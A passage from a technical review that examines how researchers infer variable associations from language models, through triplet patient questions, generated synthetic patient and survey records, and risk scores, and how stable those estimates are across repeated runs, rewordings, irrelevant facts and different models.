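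The researchers also moved the two fixed patients from −0.5 and 0.5 to higher or lower values, keeping them one standard deviation apart. Estimates for most pairs stayed steady while the centre was within about one standard deviation of the average, and shrank towards zero further out. The researchers expected this because patients become harder to tell apart at the extremes. But a model that applied the same straight-line rule everywhere would give the same slope ratio at any centre, so the shrinkage suggests that the rule changes across the range. This matters for COPD because many patients have airflow well below the range where the estimates were steady.

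The two models gave similar patterns, though the correlations from gpt-oss-20b were slightly weaker. Kabus and colleagues suggest that the smaller model has learned the associations less strongly. Agreement between two models from one developer is limited evidence, because they may share training text and therefore errors.

### How the estimate depends on the model's decision rule

To convert slope ratios into a correlation, Kabus and colleagues have to assume how the model chooses. They assume that it treats Patient 3's stated airflow as a noisy measurement of the true airflow, also predicts the true airflow from gas transfer, and averages the two, giving more weight to the more precise one. They don't test what the estimator returns under this or other rules. The calculations below do, starting from the estimator's equations.

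Put both measurements on a scale where their variance is 1. Let r be the correlation that the model uses and s the variance of the measurement noise. The prediction of airflow from gas transfer is r × y. The paper gives the variance of its error as s + 1 − r², where 1 − r² is the variation in airflow that gas transfer can't explain. The error variance of the stated airflow is s. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its error variance gives

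slope ratio = r × s / (s + 1 − r²)

If the noise is the same for both measurements, the swapped questions give the same ratio, and the square root of the product is this ratio rather than r. With r = 0.7 and s = 0.5, the ratio is 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.01, or about 0.35, so the method would report about half the correlation that the model was using.

| Correlation the model uses | Estimate if s = 0.1 | Estimate if s = 0.5 | Estimate if s = 2 |
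|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Under this rule the estimate is always too close to zero, except when the correlation is zero or perfect. It approaches r only if the noise is much larger than the real differences between patients, which would make the measurements nearly useless. The ranking of pairs can also be wrong. A correlation of 0.7 between two precise measurements gives the same estimate, 0.11, as a correlation of 0.3 between two noisier ones.

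The paper's formula also appears to include the noise twice. The prediction from gas transfer doesn't use the noisy airflow reading, so the variance of its error should be 1 − r². The slope ratio then becomes r × s / (1 − r²). For r = 0.7 and s = 0.5 this gives 0.69, which is almost right, but only by coincidence. With the same r, it gives 0.14 if s is 0.1 and 1.37 if s is 1, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

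A model might follow a different rule, one closer to the wording of the prompt. It could fill in the missing gas transfer values and then pick the patient at the shorter straight-line distance. With a correlation of 0.7, Patient 1's airflow of −0.5 implies a gas transfer of −0.35, and Patient 2's 0.5 implies 0.35. Patient 3, at −0.2 and 1.0, is then 1.38 units from Patient 1 and 0.96 from Patient 2, so the answer is 2. More generally, Patient 2 is closer whenever

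x + r × y > 0

so the slope ratio is r. The swapped questions also give r, and the method returns exactly 0.7.

A statistician might object to straight-line distance because it ignores the correlation. When two measurements usually rise together, a patient who is high on one and low on the other is more unusual than a patient who is high on both. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

d² = (Δx² − 2r × Δx × Δy + Δy²) / (1 − r²)

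where Δx and Δy are the differences between two patients in airflow and gas transfer. By this measure, Patient 3 is 1.62 units from Patient 1 and 1.74 from Patient 2, so the answer changes to 1. The terms in y cancel, and Patient 2 is closer only when x is above zero. The filled-in gas transfer values came entirely from airflow, so they add no information about which patient is the better match. The method returns 0, even though the model used a correlation of 0.7 both to fill in the values and to calculate the distances.

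| Decision rule, with a correlation of 0.7 | Answer is 2 when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average two noisy estimates (s = 0.5) | x + 0.35y > 0 | 0.35 |
| Fill in and use straight-line distance | x + 0.7y > 0 | 0.70 |
| Fill in and use Mahalanobis distance | x > 0 | 0 |

Each rule divides the grid with a straight line, so logistic regression would fit all of them equally well, and the good fit in the experiments can't show which rule the model followed. The many estimates well away from zero rule out a model that always used Mahalanobis distance. But an estimate near zero, such as the −0.04 for a nerve-damage marker and a test of thinking speed in multiple sclerosis, could reflect either a weak association or a rule that ignores the extra value.

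The same ambiguity affects the comparison of model sizes. Swapping the measurements cancels a model's emphasis on airflow or gas transfer, but not a tendency to underweight whichever value is missing for the other two patients. If the model gives that value half its proper weight in both versions, both slope ratios halve, and so does the estimate. The weaker correlations from gpt-oss-20b could come from this underweighting rather than from weaker associations.

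Researchers could test the method's accuracy by inventing two blood markers, stating in the prompt that their correlation is 0.7, and checking whether the method returns 0.7. They could repeat this for other values and use any errors to correct the estimates for real markers. Kabus and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Two instructions in the prompt

The prompt tells the model to infer the missing values for Patients 1 and 2, which encourages it to fill in values and compare them, and it doesn't mention measurement noise. The method may therefore recover the right correlation for a different reason from the one in the paper. The method is also less indirect than it first appears, because to fill in gas transfer from airflow, the model has to use some figure for how one changes with the other, and on this scale that figure is the correlation itself. The researcher learns what figure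 the model uses when told to infer the missing values, but not whether it would link the two measurements when comparing real patients without that instruction.

According to the other instruction, clinical variables and biomarkers tend to be highly correlated. If this leads a model that uses straight-line distance to fill in the missing values with a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.7, its estimate will be 0.9. The direct prompt didn't include this sentence, so the two methods started from different information. Most of the estimated correlations between blood markers and clinical scores in multiple sclerosis were 0.25 or lower, so the sentence didn't make every estimate high, but it may have raised them all somewhat. Running the same grid without the sentence would measure its effect, but the paper doesn't include such a run.

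### What one wording can't show

All the triplet estimates use one basic wording, with only the specialty, variables and population changing. A confidence interval from such a fit covers only the variation between answers to that wording. Suppose the estimate varies between equally reasonable wordings with a variance of A, and that the fit for any one wording has an error variance of B. The average over m wordings then has a variance of

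(A + B) / m

With only one wording, m is 1 and the data contain no information about A. Collecting more answers reduces B and narrows the reported interval but doesn't change A. If the standard deviation between wordings is 0.1 and the standard error of the fit is 0.02, the reported interval extends 0.04 on either side of the estimate. An interval that also allowed for the choice of wording would extend 0.20 on either side.

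There are no published figures for A with this method, but wording matters in similar tasks. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models as judges of written text and found that rewording the instructions reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.03 to 0.18 on the benchmark's agreement score. The loss measured in one software setting didn't carry over to another, so a user can't take a published figure for A and add it to the triplet interval.

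The type of task can also matter. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) measured how similar people find 30 tools and reptiles, using triplet questions, ratings of pairs and lists of features, and gave similar tasks to GPT-3 and two smaller models. The similarity maps built from people's answers agreed well, with any two sharing 72% to 96% of their variation. Maps built from one model's answers to different tasks agreed less. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason not to treat a triplet estimate as the model's one true association.

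Writing patients as numbers adds another possible source of error, because a model might compare the digits rather than the values. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two test tubes was closer to a required concentration. In one question the target was 785 parts per million and the choices were 685 and 791. Llama-3.1-8b picked the wrong tube, the one with more matching digits, in 37% of such questions. GPT-4o did so in 0.02%. In the triplet prompt, the fixed patients' values of −0.5 and 0.5 differ only by a minus sign, so a model that compares digits might confuse them. The smooth results from gpt-oss-120b suggest that this was not a serious problem for that model, but a weaker model would need checking.

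### When comparisons are worth the extra work

One advantage of this method is that it needs no access to a model's internal workings, so researchers can use it on commercial models. It also doesn't depend on the model's ability to state a correlation, and a question about three invented patients is unlikely to have a published answer. The grid shows how the choice changes from one patient to the next, which a stated correlation of 0.4 would not show.

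There is also evidence that triplet answers contain clinical information. Kabus, Hindel and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Multimodal Chronic Wound Embeddings with Expert Triplet Agreement*, had gpt-oss-120b compare written descriptions of wounds from a rare skin disease. They used 68,913 of its answers to place 53 wound images on a map, with similar wounds close together. The map agreed with a dermatologist's triplet judgments 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A map built directly from the model's internal activity agreed only 58.9% of the time. The smaller gpt-oss-20b reached 61.7%. Only one dermatologist took part, and they judged photographs while the model was given written descriptions. The results also concern overall similarity, not correlations between measurements.

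Comparisons can be more or less reliable than direct scores. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), models gave the same kind of text different scores in different languages, but their choices between two texts stayed accurate. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that when two answers followed the instructions equally well, models tended to prefer the longer or more confident one, and that direct scores were less affected by these traits. Both studies concern the quality of text, but they suggest that using triplet questions about patients removes some errors, such as a tendency to give high numbers, and introduces others.

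The argument for inferring associations from a model's choices is strongest if the numbers it states differ from the ones that guide its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four diagnosis tasks in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained some information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities lacked. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

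Newer models seem to show less of a gap. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 patients who might have kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. The researchers then predicted each answer from the others. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, both in this task and in tasks outside medicine. For weak models, it had much less. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that stated and decision-based probabilities matched more closely in GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than in Llama 4. All of this work concerns the probability of a single event, so a model could be consistent about one patient's risk of kidney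 disease and still state a correlation that it doesn't use.

Research on people also gives some support to direct queries. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of getting experts to judge how strongly variables are related, and found that asking directly for the correlation was the most accurate. Models are not human experts, but the result shows that an indirect method isn't automatically better. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on triplet questions, using correlations from patient data as the standard.

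Kabus and colleagues call their method exploratory. They acknowledge that it depends on the assumed link between slopes and correlations, may miss relations that aren't straight lines, and has so far covered only two diseases and a few models. For now, it is better suited to finding pairs of measurements worth examining further than to supplying a correlation for a calculation. A researcher who uses it could also run 50 direct queries for each pair, which would take about 6% as many requests as the method itself. If the two methods give opposite signs, at least one is wrong about the association the model uses.

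## Associations implied by the patients and risk scores a model generates

A triplet question still directs the model to the measurements under study. Researchers can be less direct by having a model invent patients, or score the risk of patients they describe, without mentioning any association. They then calculate associations from the output as they would from ordinary data. These associations matter in practice because people use model-written records to populate epidemic simulations, replace confidential hospital data and stand in for psychiatric patients, and anyone who analyses those records will find the associations the model put there.

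### From generated output to an association

Suppose the doctors at the imaginary clinic give a model the smoking status and housing of each of their 1,040 patients and ask it whether the patient caught a chest infection last winter. If the model reported infections at the true rates, the doctors could count its answers like real ones and would get an odds ratio of about 3 for crowding.

An advantage of complete records over a list of direct answers is that the correlations calculated from them can all hold in one population, because they already do in the generated one. Separate answers may contradict each other. For example, a model might state a correlation of 0.9 between A and B, 0.9 between B and C, and 0 between A and C, although the first two require the third to be at least 0.62.

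Running the model at temperature 0, where it always gives the most probable answer, can make it impossible to calculate an association. One in three of the clinic's smokers in crowded homes caught an infection, and the risk was lower for everyone else, so "no infection" is the more probable answer for every patient. Even a model with every risk exactly right would therefore generate 1,040 patients without an infection.

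Asking for a risk score avoids this problem but can inflate correlations. Suppose the model gives each patient the true risk, which is 33% for smokers in crowded homes, 11% for non-smokers in uncrowded homes and 20% for the other two groups. The correlation between these scores and crowding is 0.89, while the correlation between actual infections and crowding is 0.22. The scores depend only on housing and smoking, but real infections also depend on luck and on everything the descriptions leave out. Comparing the average scores for crowded and uncrowded homes is safer. Here the averages are 30% and 12.5%, which give the correct odds ratio of 3.

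### People who inject drugs, housed and homeless

*Large Language Model-Generated Behavioral Patterns for Epidemiological Modeling* (Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind, 2026) tested whether behaviour generated by a language model contains the associations that epidemiologists have found in real people. The study covered hepatitis C, a liver infection that spreads through shared needles. Simulations of its spread need details such as how often people inject and with whom, but surveys supply few of them.

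The team took 224 profiles of people who inject drugs from an earlier simulation of Chicago, whose starting population came mainly from a needle-exchange survey. They gave two versions of each profile, in separate prompts, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and gpt-oss-120b, all at temperature 0. The person had been in stable housing for at least a year in one version and homeless for at least a month in the other, with everything else the same. Each model described the person's behaviour over a typical four weeks in 2026, when the person knew that fentanyl was in the drug supply. The eleven outcomes included weekly injections, injections in public places, use of other people's syringes, overdoses and enrolment in treatment.

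Since every person appears in both conditions, the effect of housing is the difference between the two answers. Mao and colleagues summarized it as

d_z = mean of the differences / standard deviation of the differences

All three models portrayed homeless people as injecting in public more often, with d_z between 1.48 and 5.90. At the upper end, the average increase is almost six times the standard deviation of the changes, so practically every profile must have changed in the same direction. The other effects of housing were much smaller, at 0.65 or less, and varied in direction.

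The researchers calculated correlations between pairs of outcomes, such as injection frequency and overdose, across the generated records and compared their directions with those in published studies. Of 32 associations, 28 had a clear published direction, seven of them involving housing. In separate prompts, the researchers asked each model directly for the direction of each association.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek v3.2 | gpt-oss-120b |
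|---|---|---|---|
| Right when asked directly | 26 of 28 | 25 of 28 | 23 of 28 |
| Right in generated records | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Wrong in generated records | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| No direction, for lack of variation | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Conditional recovery | 82% | 76% | 68% |
| Unconditional recovery | 64% | 46% | 68% |

The two recovery rates differ in how they treat an outcome that has the same value in every record. Such an outcome correlates with nothing, so its pairs have no direction. Conditional recovery leaves these pairs out and divides the number of correct directions by the number of pairs that have one. Unconditional recovery divides by all 28 pairs, so a missing direction counts as a failure. The conditional rate can overstate a model's performance, since a model that varied only two outcomes and got the direction between them right would score 100%. The unconditional rate is more relevant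 to someone who wants to run a simulation on the records, because losing a real association to a constant outcome is an error in the data, just as getting its direction wrong is.

Two outcomes account for all the missing directions. Claude and DeepSeek each gave everyone the same treatment status, and DeepSeek also gave everyone the same number of overdoses. One would expect this at temperature 0 if the same answer was the most probable one for every profile, as with the infections at the clinic. Mao and colleagues chose that setting to reduce random variation and didn't try a higher one, so this explanation is untested.

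### Mostly positive associations

Marking every pair as positive would recover the published directions about as well as the models' generated records do. Of the 28 published associations, 18 are positive, so this rule gets 18 right, the same number as Claude's records. Excluding the pairs without variation leaves 22 for Claude and 17 for DeepSeek. The rule gets 18 and 13 of these right, again matching each model's records. The records from gpt-oss-120b beat the rule by one pair. Mao and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from their list of published directions. Direct answers beat the rule by more, with 23 to 26 right.

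Claude's records lost or reversed at least eight of the ten negative associations. Six of these involved treatment, which was the same in every record. Another was between how often people inject drugs and how often they smoke or snort them instead. Claude correctly called this association negative when asked, but the correlation in its records was +0.85, perhaps because it wrote some people as heavy users who do more of everything. Treatment did vary in the records from gpt-oss-120b, and four of the six associations between treatment and other outcomes had the right sign. One of those four correlations was only −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero in 448 records.

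The published directions aren't a perfect standard either. In both the statements and the patient records that all three models generated, people with more injection partners used other people's syringes more often. Mao and colleagues mark both as wrong based on three studies, but two of those had results too uncertain to rule out the opposite direction. Many of the published figures are also adjusted for other variables, while the correlations in the records are not.

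### Risk scores and rewording

For its survey comparison, the team described 70 participants in a 2004 New York health survey, 35 with hepatitis C antibodies and 35 without, and had each model score each person's risk from 0 to 100. The descriptions included drug use but not housing. The AUC, a standard measure of such scores, is the probability that a randomly chosen infected person scores higher than a randomly chosen uninfected one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Claude reached 0.85, DeepSeek 0.83 and gpt-oss-120b 0.78.

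Mao and colleagues then correlated twelve characteristics, such as age, smoking and cholesterol, with the scores and with the actual test results. The two sets of correlations differed by 0.15 to 0.18 on average. This difference is hard to interpret because even perfect scores would correlate more strongly with the characteristics than infections do. Part of it is also due to chance, since a correlation among 70 people has a standard error of about 0.12.

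They also compared ten correlations between behaviours with those in the Chicago simulation, and found average differences of 0.11 to 0.13. But the simulation isn't patient data, and the records meant to describe people after six months described them after a median of three and a half years. Neither comparison gives the error from predicting no correlation for every pair, so readers can't tell whether the models did better than that.

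Finally, the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and checked whether housing still affected each person in the same direction. Across nine numerical outcomes and 224 people, the direction stayed the same in 83% of cases for Claude, 93% for DeepSeek and 57% for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek's constant outcomes raise its figure, because "no difference" in both versions counts as agreement. DeepSeek was the most consistent model, but its records recovered the fewest associations. For gpt-oss-120b, the direction for injection frequency matched in only 34% of cases. Unrelated answers would match in a third of cases if increases, decreases and no difference were equally common.

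Direct answers changed much less. Claude and DeepSeek each gave the same direction for 31 of the 32 associations after rewording, and gpt-oss-120b did so for 28.

### One person per request or ten

Mao and colleagues described one person in each prompt. Many researchers save time by requesting dozens at once, so the previous people are in the model's context when it writes each new one. In *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, Robinson (2026) measured how this affects the associations.

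His main experiment used 2,000 profiles from the European Social Survey, 100 from each of 20 countries. For each profile, the model generated 19 answers on matters such as happiness, health and trust in the police, with three real people's answers provided as examples. Robinson requested the same profiles either one at a time or ten at a time, three times over, and compared the 171 correlations between answers within countries with those among real respondents.

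| | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, one person per request | 0.183 | 0.187 |
| Average error, ten per request | 0.278 | 0.415 |
| Increase across the three runs | 48–58% | 114–127% |
| Average strength, one per request (real: 0.193) | 0.360 | 0.355 |
| Average strength, ten per request (real: 0.193) | 0.459 | 0.596 |

Most of the additional error was exaggeration. With one person per request, the generated correlations were already almost twice as strong as the real ones, and grouping people made them stronger still. Their order still mostly matched that of the real correlations, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 for both models at ten people per request. When Robinson multiplied all the generated correlations by the single number that brought them closest to the real ones, the error fell to about 0.10 for both request sizes. He needed the real correlations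 to find that number, so a researcher without patient data couldn't make the same correction.

Generating even two people per request increased the error. In a version of the experiment with a fixed output format, Llama's error was 0.184 with one person, 0.270 with two, 0.365 with five and 0.410 with ten. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 didn't remove the effect. Larger commercial models can also exaggerate correlations. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 generated people whose trust in the police correlated with their happiness at 0.49, while the real correlation was 0.21. With one person per request, the model's correlation was 0.38, but Robinson used different profiles for that test, so request size may not explain the whole difference.

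The health data came from NHANES, the US survey that Hobor and colleagues used to test stated percentages. Robinson had the models generate five measurements for adults: income relative to the poverty line, body mass index (BMI), self-rated health, a depression score and minutes spent sitting each day. Pairing these measurements gives ten correlations.

| Average error in the ten NHANES correlations | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
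|---|---|---|
| Predicting zero for every pair | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| One person per request | 0.249 | 0.332 |
| Ten people per request | 0.396 | 0.517 |
| One per request, after the best single multiplier | 0.074 | 0.098 |

Predicting zero correlation for every pair of measurements was more accurate than using either model's records, even when each request asked for only one person. The real correlations are weak, averaging 0.16 in size, while those in the one-person records averaged 0.38 for Qwen and 0.46 for Llama. The records did contain information, though. As the last row shows, once the exaggeration was removed, the error was well below that of predicting zero, and 90% of the generated correlations had the right sign. The records could therefore give some indication of which pairs of measurements are most closely related, but anyone who needs correlations for a calculation would do better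 to use zeros than the generated values.

Ordinary quality checks could miss the problem. Requesting several people at once made each measurement's distribution more realistic in both NHANES tests, so a researcher who compared only averages and spreads with real data would choose the larger requests. The effect on partial associations was mixed. In a regression that predicted the depression score from the other four measurements, ten-person requests increased the error in Qwen's coefficients from 0.098 to 0.137 but reduced the error in Llama's from 0.134 to 0.120.

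### How earlier patients change later ones

To test whether the earlier answers cause the distortion, Robinson gave the model ten identical profiles and wrote the first nine people's answers himself. Their BMIs were 20, 22 and so on up to 36, and their sitting times ran from 120 to 600 minutes a day. He paired the same values in two ways, so that people with higher BMIs sat longer in one version and less in the other. He varied the order of the nine people, repeated each order three times, and correlated BMI with sitting time only among the tenth people, whose answers the model generated.

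| Pairing of the nine supplied people | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher BMI, more sitting | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Higher BMI, less sitting | −0.67 | −0.33 |

The correlation changed sign in both models. In the same experiment with trust in parliament and the courts, Qwen's correlation again changed sign, while Llama's fell from 0.73 to 0.04. An association in a group of generated patients may therefore come from the first few patients and be weak evidence of what the model learned in training. If those patients show an unusual pattern, later ones can extend it.

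Copying a correlation from the earlier people can't fully explain why their presence increases the error. In another test, Robinson let Qwen generate the earlier people itself and then prevented it from using their answers. This reduced the NHANES error from 0.367 to 0.197 with nine earlier people, and from 0.324 to 0.213 with only one, even though a single person can't show a correlation. The error still stayed above the 0.160 for predicting zero, so requesting one person at a time helps but doesn't solve the problem.

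### Hospital records with more variables

The records discussed so far had at most 19 generated variables, but a real hospital record can have hundreds. Lin, Yu and Lee (2025), in *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, examined what happens as the number grows. They used OpenAI's o1 to generate intensive-care patients modelled on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive-care units. They then trained a standard program on 1,000 generated patients to predict who would die, and tested it on real patients. It can predict real deaths well only if the generated records link the variables to death in roughly the way real records do.

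| Variables generated | AUC on real patients | AUC on other generated patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

With 20 variables, the program did barely better than guessing on real patients. The researchers added variables in order of importance, so the 20 still included the five that had worked well alone. In the last column, a program trained on some of the generated patients couldn't predict deaths among the others either, so the records contained almost no usable association between the variables and death. The associations seem to have disappeared, unlike Robinson's, which were too strong.

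The realism of individual variables was again a poor guide to the realism of associations. Lin and colleagues tried four ways of prompting for all 83 variables. The method whose individual variables came closest to the real distributions gave an AUC of 0.51, while one with much less realistic variables gave 0.62. Generating more patients helped when there were few variables. With ten variables, increasing the number of generated patients from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the AUC on real patients from 0.81 to 0.92. All of this evidence is indirect, because the tests concern only links with death and the team didn't report correlations between the other variables.

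A model may also fail to reproduce an association that the prompt states. Barr, Guo and Sezgin (2025), in *Zero-Shot Generation of Synthetic Neurosurgical Data with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o a summary of 139 older patients who had undergone brain surgery in Milan. The summary included a correlation of 0.57 between the severity of complications and whether the patient left hospital less able to function. They instructed the model to meet every condition exactly. Ten runs gave correlations from 0.18 to 0.77, averaging 0.47. Random samples of 139 patients from a population with a correlation of 0.57 would usually give correlations between about 0.46 and 0.68, so chance alone is unlikely to explain that range.

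GPT-4o returned each dataset as a spreadsheet, and every patient's BMI matched their height and weight, so the model probably wrote a short program to draw the numbers instead of composing the patients one by one. In that case, any two variables that the code doesn't link will be almost uncorrelated. If o1 worked the same way, that could also explain why associations disappeared from the larger intensive-care records. Barr and colleagues tested only the one correlation that was above 0.5 in the real data, and note that performance with more variables is unknown.

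### Stated against generated associations

The gap that Mao and colleagues found in the direction of associations also appears in their size. In an earlier experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, Robinson looked at how trust in the police correlates with income, happiness and satisfaction with democracy. The real correlations averaged 0.18. When he asked the model for the correlations directly, its answers averaged about 0.28, and some of the sets of correlations it returned were invalid. In the people the model generated, the correlations averaged 0.70.

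These results complicate the argument for relying on a model's behaviour rather than its stated numbers. Yamin and colleagues found that a model's decisions about a patient contained information that its stated probabilities lacked. Here the stated associations were closer to the evidence than the generated ones, so a researcher can't approve a model as a source of synthetic patients just by testing its knowledge of epidemiology. The difference may arise because medical papers often state directly that homelessness raises the risk of overdose, and a model can answer a question about it from similar sentences. To reproduce the association in records, the model has to make overdose more common among homeless patients than among others, by the right amount, across hundreds of people.

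It would go too far to conclude that the models hold two conflicting sets of associations. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers collected the records. Robinson sets out a standard identity that helps to show why:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Cov(m₁, m₂) + average of Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | profile)

Cov is the covariance, which is a correlation before scaling. Y₁ and Y₂ are two outcomes, such as injection frequency and overdoses, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages for each profile. The first term on the right comes from differences between profiles. The second comes from differences between people with the same profile, since those who inject more may also overdose more. At temperature 0, each profile has essentially one answer, so the second term disappears. That answer is the most probable one rather than the average, which distorts the first term too. Mao and colleagues' records could therefore miss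 an association that is present in the model's probabilities.

Generating each profile many times at temperature 1, in separate requests, would show how much of the gap remains. Robinson's one-person records, also generated at temperature 1, still exaggerated the NHANES correlations, so the gap probably wouldn't close completely. It is also unknown whether direct answers predict which model will generate better records. Among Mao and colleagues' three models, gpt-oss-120b got the fewest directions right when asked and the most right in its records, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

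## Measuring stability across repeats, wordings and models

A model's answer about an association can change by chance when the software samples words, or with the wording of the question, the other facts in the prompt, the answer format or the model. An answer can be stable in one of these respects and not in another, so repeating the same question can overstate reliability. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, a study from outside medicine, measured how differently models rate humans and AI. Results from two halves of the repeated answers correlated at 0.98, but results from different wordings correlated at 0.53 on average, and results in English and Chinese at 0.56.

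To separate the sources of variation, a study has to change one of them and hold the others fixed.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated draws) | Model, prompt and settings | Standard deviation, intraclass correlation |
| Wording | Meaning, model and answer options | Flip rate |
| Irrelevant facts | Relevant facts and instructions | Change from the score without them |
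| Answer format | Question and model | Flip rate, change in the average |
| Model | Prompt and format | Share of the total variance |
| Version or software | Model name and prompt | Flip rate |

### Three measures

The standard deviation is a suitable measure of stability for numerical answers. For odds ratios, researchers should take logarithms first, so that 0.5 and 2 count as equally far from 1.

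The intraclass correlation compares the noise in repeated answers with the real differences between patients:

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance between repeats)

If a model's risk scores have a variance of 90 between patients and 10 between repeats for the same patient, the ICC is 0.9. In a ward of very similar patients, the variance between patients might be only 10, and the same variance between repeats would give an ICC of 0.5. An ICC therefore depends on the group of patients as well as the model, and may not carry over to another group.

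The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which a yes-or-no answer, a choice or a direction changes, and it depends on how the researcher counts. If a model says that crowded housing raises the risk of infection 90% of the time and lowers it 10% of the time, two of its answers will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). But the chance of at least one disagreement is 27% in three runs, 41% in five and 65% in ten, so a study that counts any disagreement as a flip will report a higher rate for the same model if it uses more runs.

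In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two small open models carry out 50 tasks, such as ordering a test if a lab value was low, five times each in a simulated hospital record system. At temperature 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and two runs of the same task led to different orders 78% of the time. In 28 tasks, the runs differed in a code, value or dose. The benchmark's pass-or-fail mark missed much of this variation, giving all five runs the same failing mark in 22 tasks even though the orders differed.

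### Repeats and prompts in diagnosis

In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) took their definitions from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is agreement under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement under different conditions chosen in advance. They gave 518 medical licensing exam questions and 90 real cases from a US network for undiagnosed diseases to GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 1B, using five prompts that each asked for a different style of diagnostic reasoning. They collected 100 answers for each combination of question or case, model and prompt, or 912,000 in total.

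To compare answers, the team used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They measured repeatability as the average similarity between runs of the same prompt. To measure reproducibility, they averaged the 100 runs of each of the five prompts and compared the averages. Averaging removes most of the chance variation between runs and leaves the effect of the prompt.

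Scores differed less between prompts on the undiagnosed cases than on the exam questions. The team suggests that the models had no memorized patterns for these cases and so reasoned more generically. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave the most similar answers across prompts on both sets, which is a reason not to treat consistency as a sign of quality. For GPT-4 on the exam questions, repeatability was about the same for right and wrong diagnoses under four of the five prompts. Under the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, the model's word probabilities were more concentrated when the diagnosis was right.

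These measures could mislead someone who is testing an association. A program that compares meanings may rate "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as similar, and could do the same with "smokers have worse lung function" and "smokers have better lung function". Extracting the direction or number from each answer and comparing those is safer. The framework also scores how much the model's uncertainty differs between prompts, so a model that was 90% sure of meningitis under one prompt and 90% sure of migraine under another could get a perfect score.

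### Rewording the same patient

The chest pain example comes from *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026), which took more care to keep the meaning fixed. The researchers had GPT-4o mini reword each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,761 passed checks by a clinician, two language models and three programs that judge whether one sentence implies another. The researchers then gave the questions to 16 open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took the option with the highest probability as the answer, without sampling, so any change in the answer had to come from the wording.

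Depending on the model and the question set, 7–17% of rewordings changed the answer. For 15–37% of questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Rewordings that recast the question or put it in everyday language tended to cause the most changes, so a patient and a doctor who ask about the same association may get different answers. Extra training on medical text made no consistent difference.

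On the harder set, Qwen2.5 1.5B changed between right and wrong on 15% of questions, the fewest of any model. It was also right only 29% of the time, when guessing among five options would score 20%, and low accuracy limits how often a model can switch between right and wrong. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical, the most accurate model on that set, changed on 37% of questions, the most of any model, yet it changed the least on the easier set. A model's stability on one set of medical questions may therefore be a poor guide to its stability on another.

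Multiple-choice questions may also make models look more stable than they are. When Mao and colleagues reworded their prompts for generated behaviour, up to 43% of the directions changed.

### Adding irrelevant facts

In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) tested whether irrelevant facts change a risk score. They invented 50 psychiatric patients with 15 characteristics each, such as diagnosis, sleep and employment. They then added up to 50 irrelevant facts, such as eye colour and favourite season, to each profile, five at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini scored each patient's risk of hospitalization. The prompt was either neutral or emphasized logic, human impact or clinical judgment. They ran every combination five times, which gave 44,000 scores.

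For each patient, the team averaged the five scores and measured how far this average differed from the original profile's average. In their abstract, they report a significant increase for all models and prompts, but their detailed results are more mixed. The difference grew significantly with the number of added facts in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt at the usual 5% level, and in 8 at the stricter level they set to allow for multiple tests. GPT-4o mini showed the effect under all four prompts and Gemini under only one.

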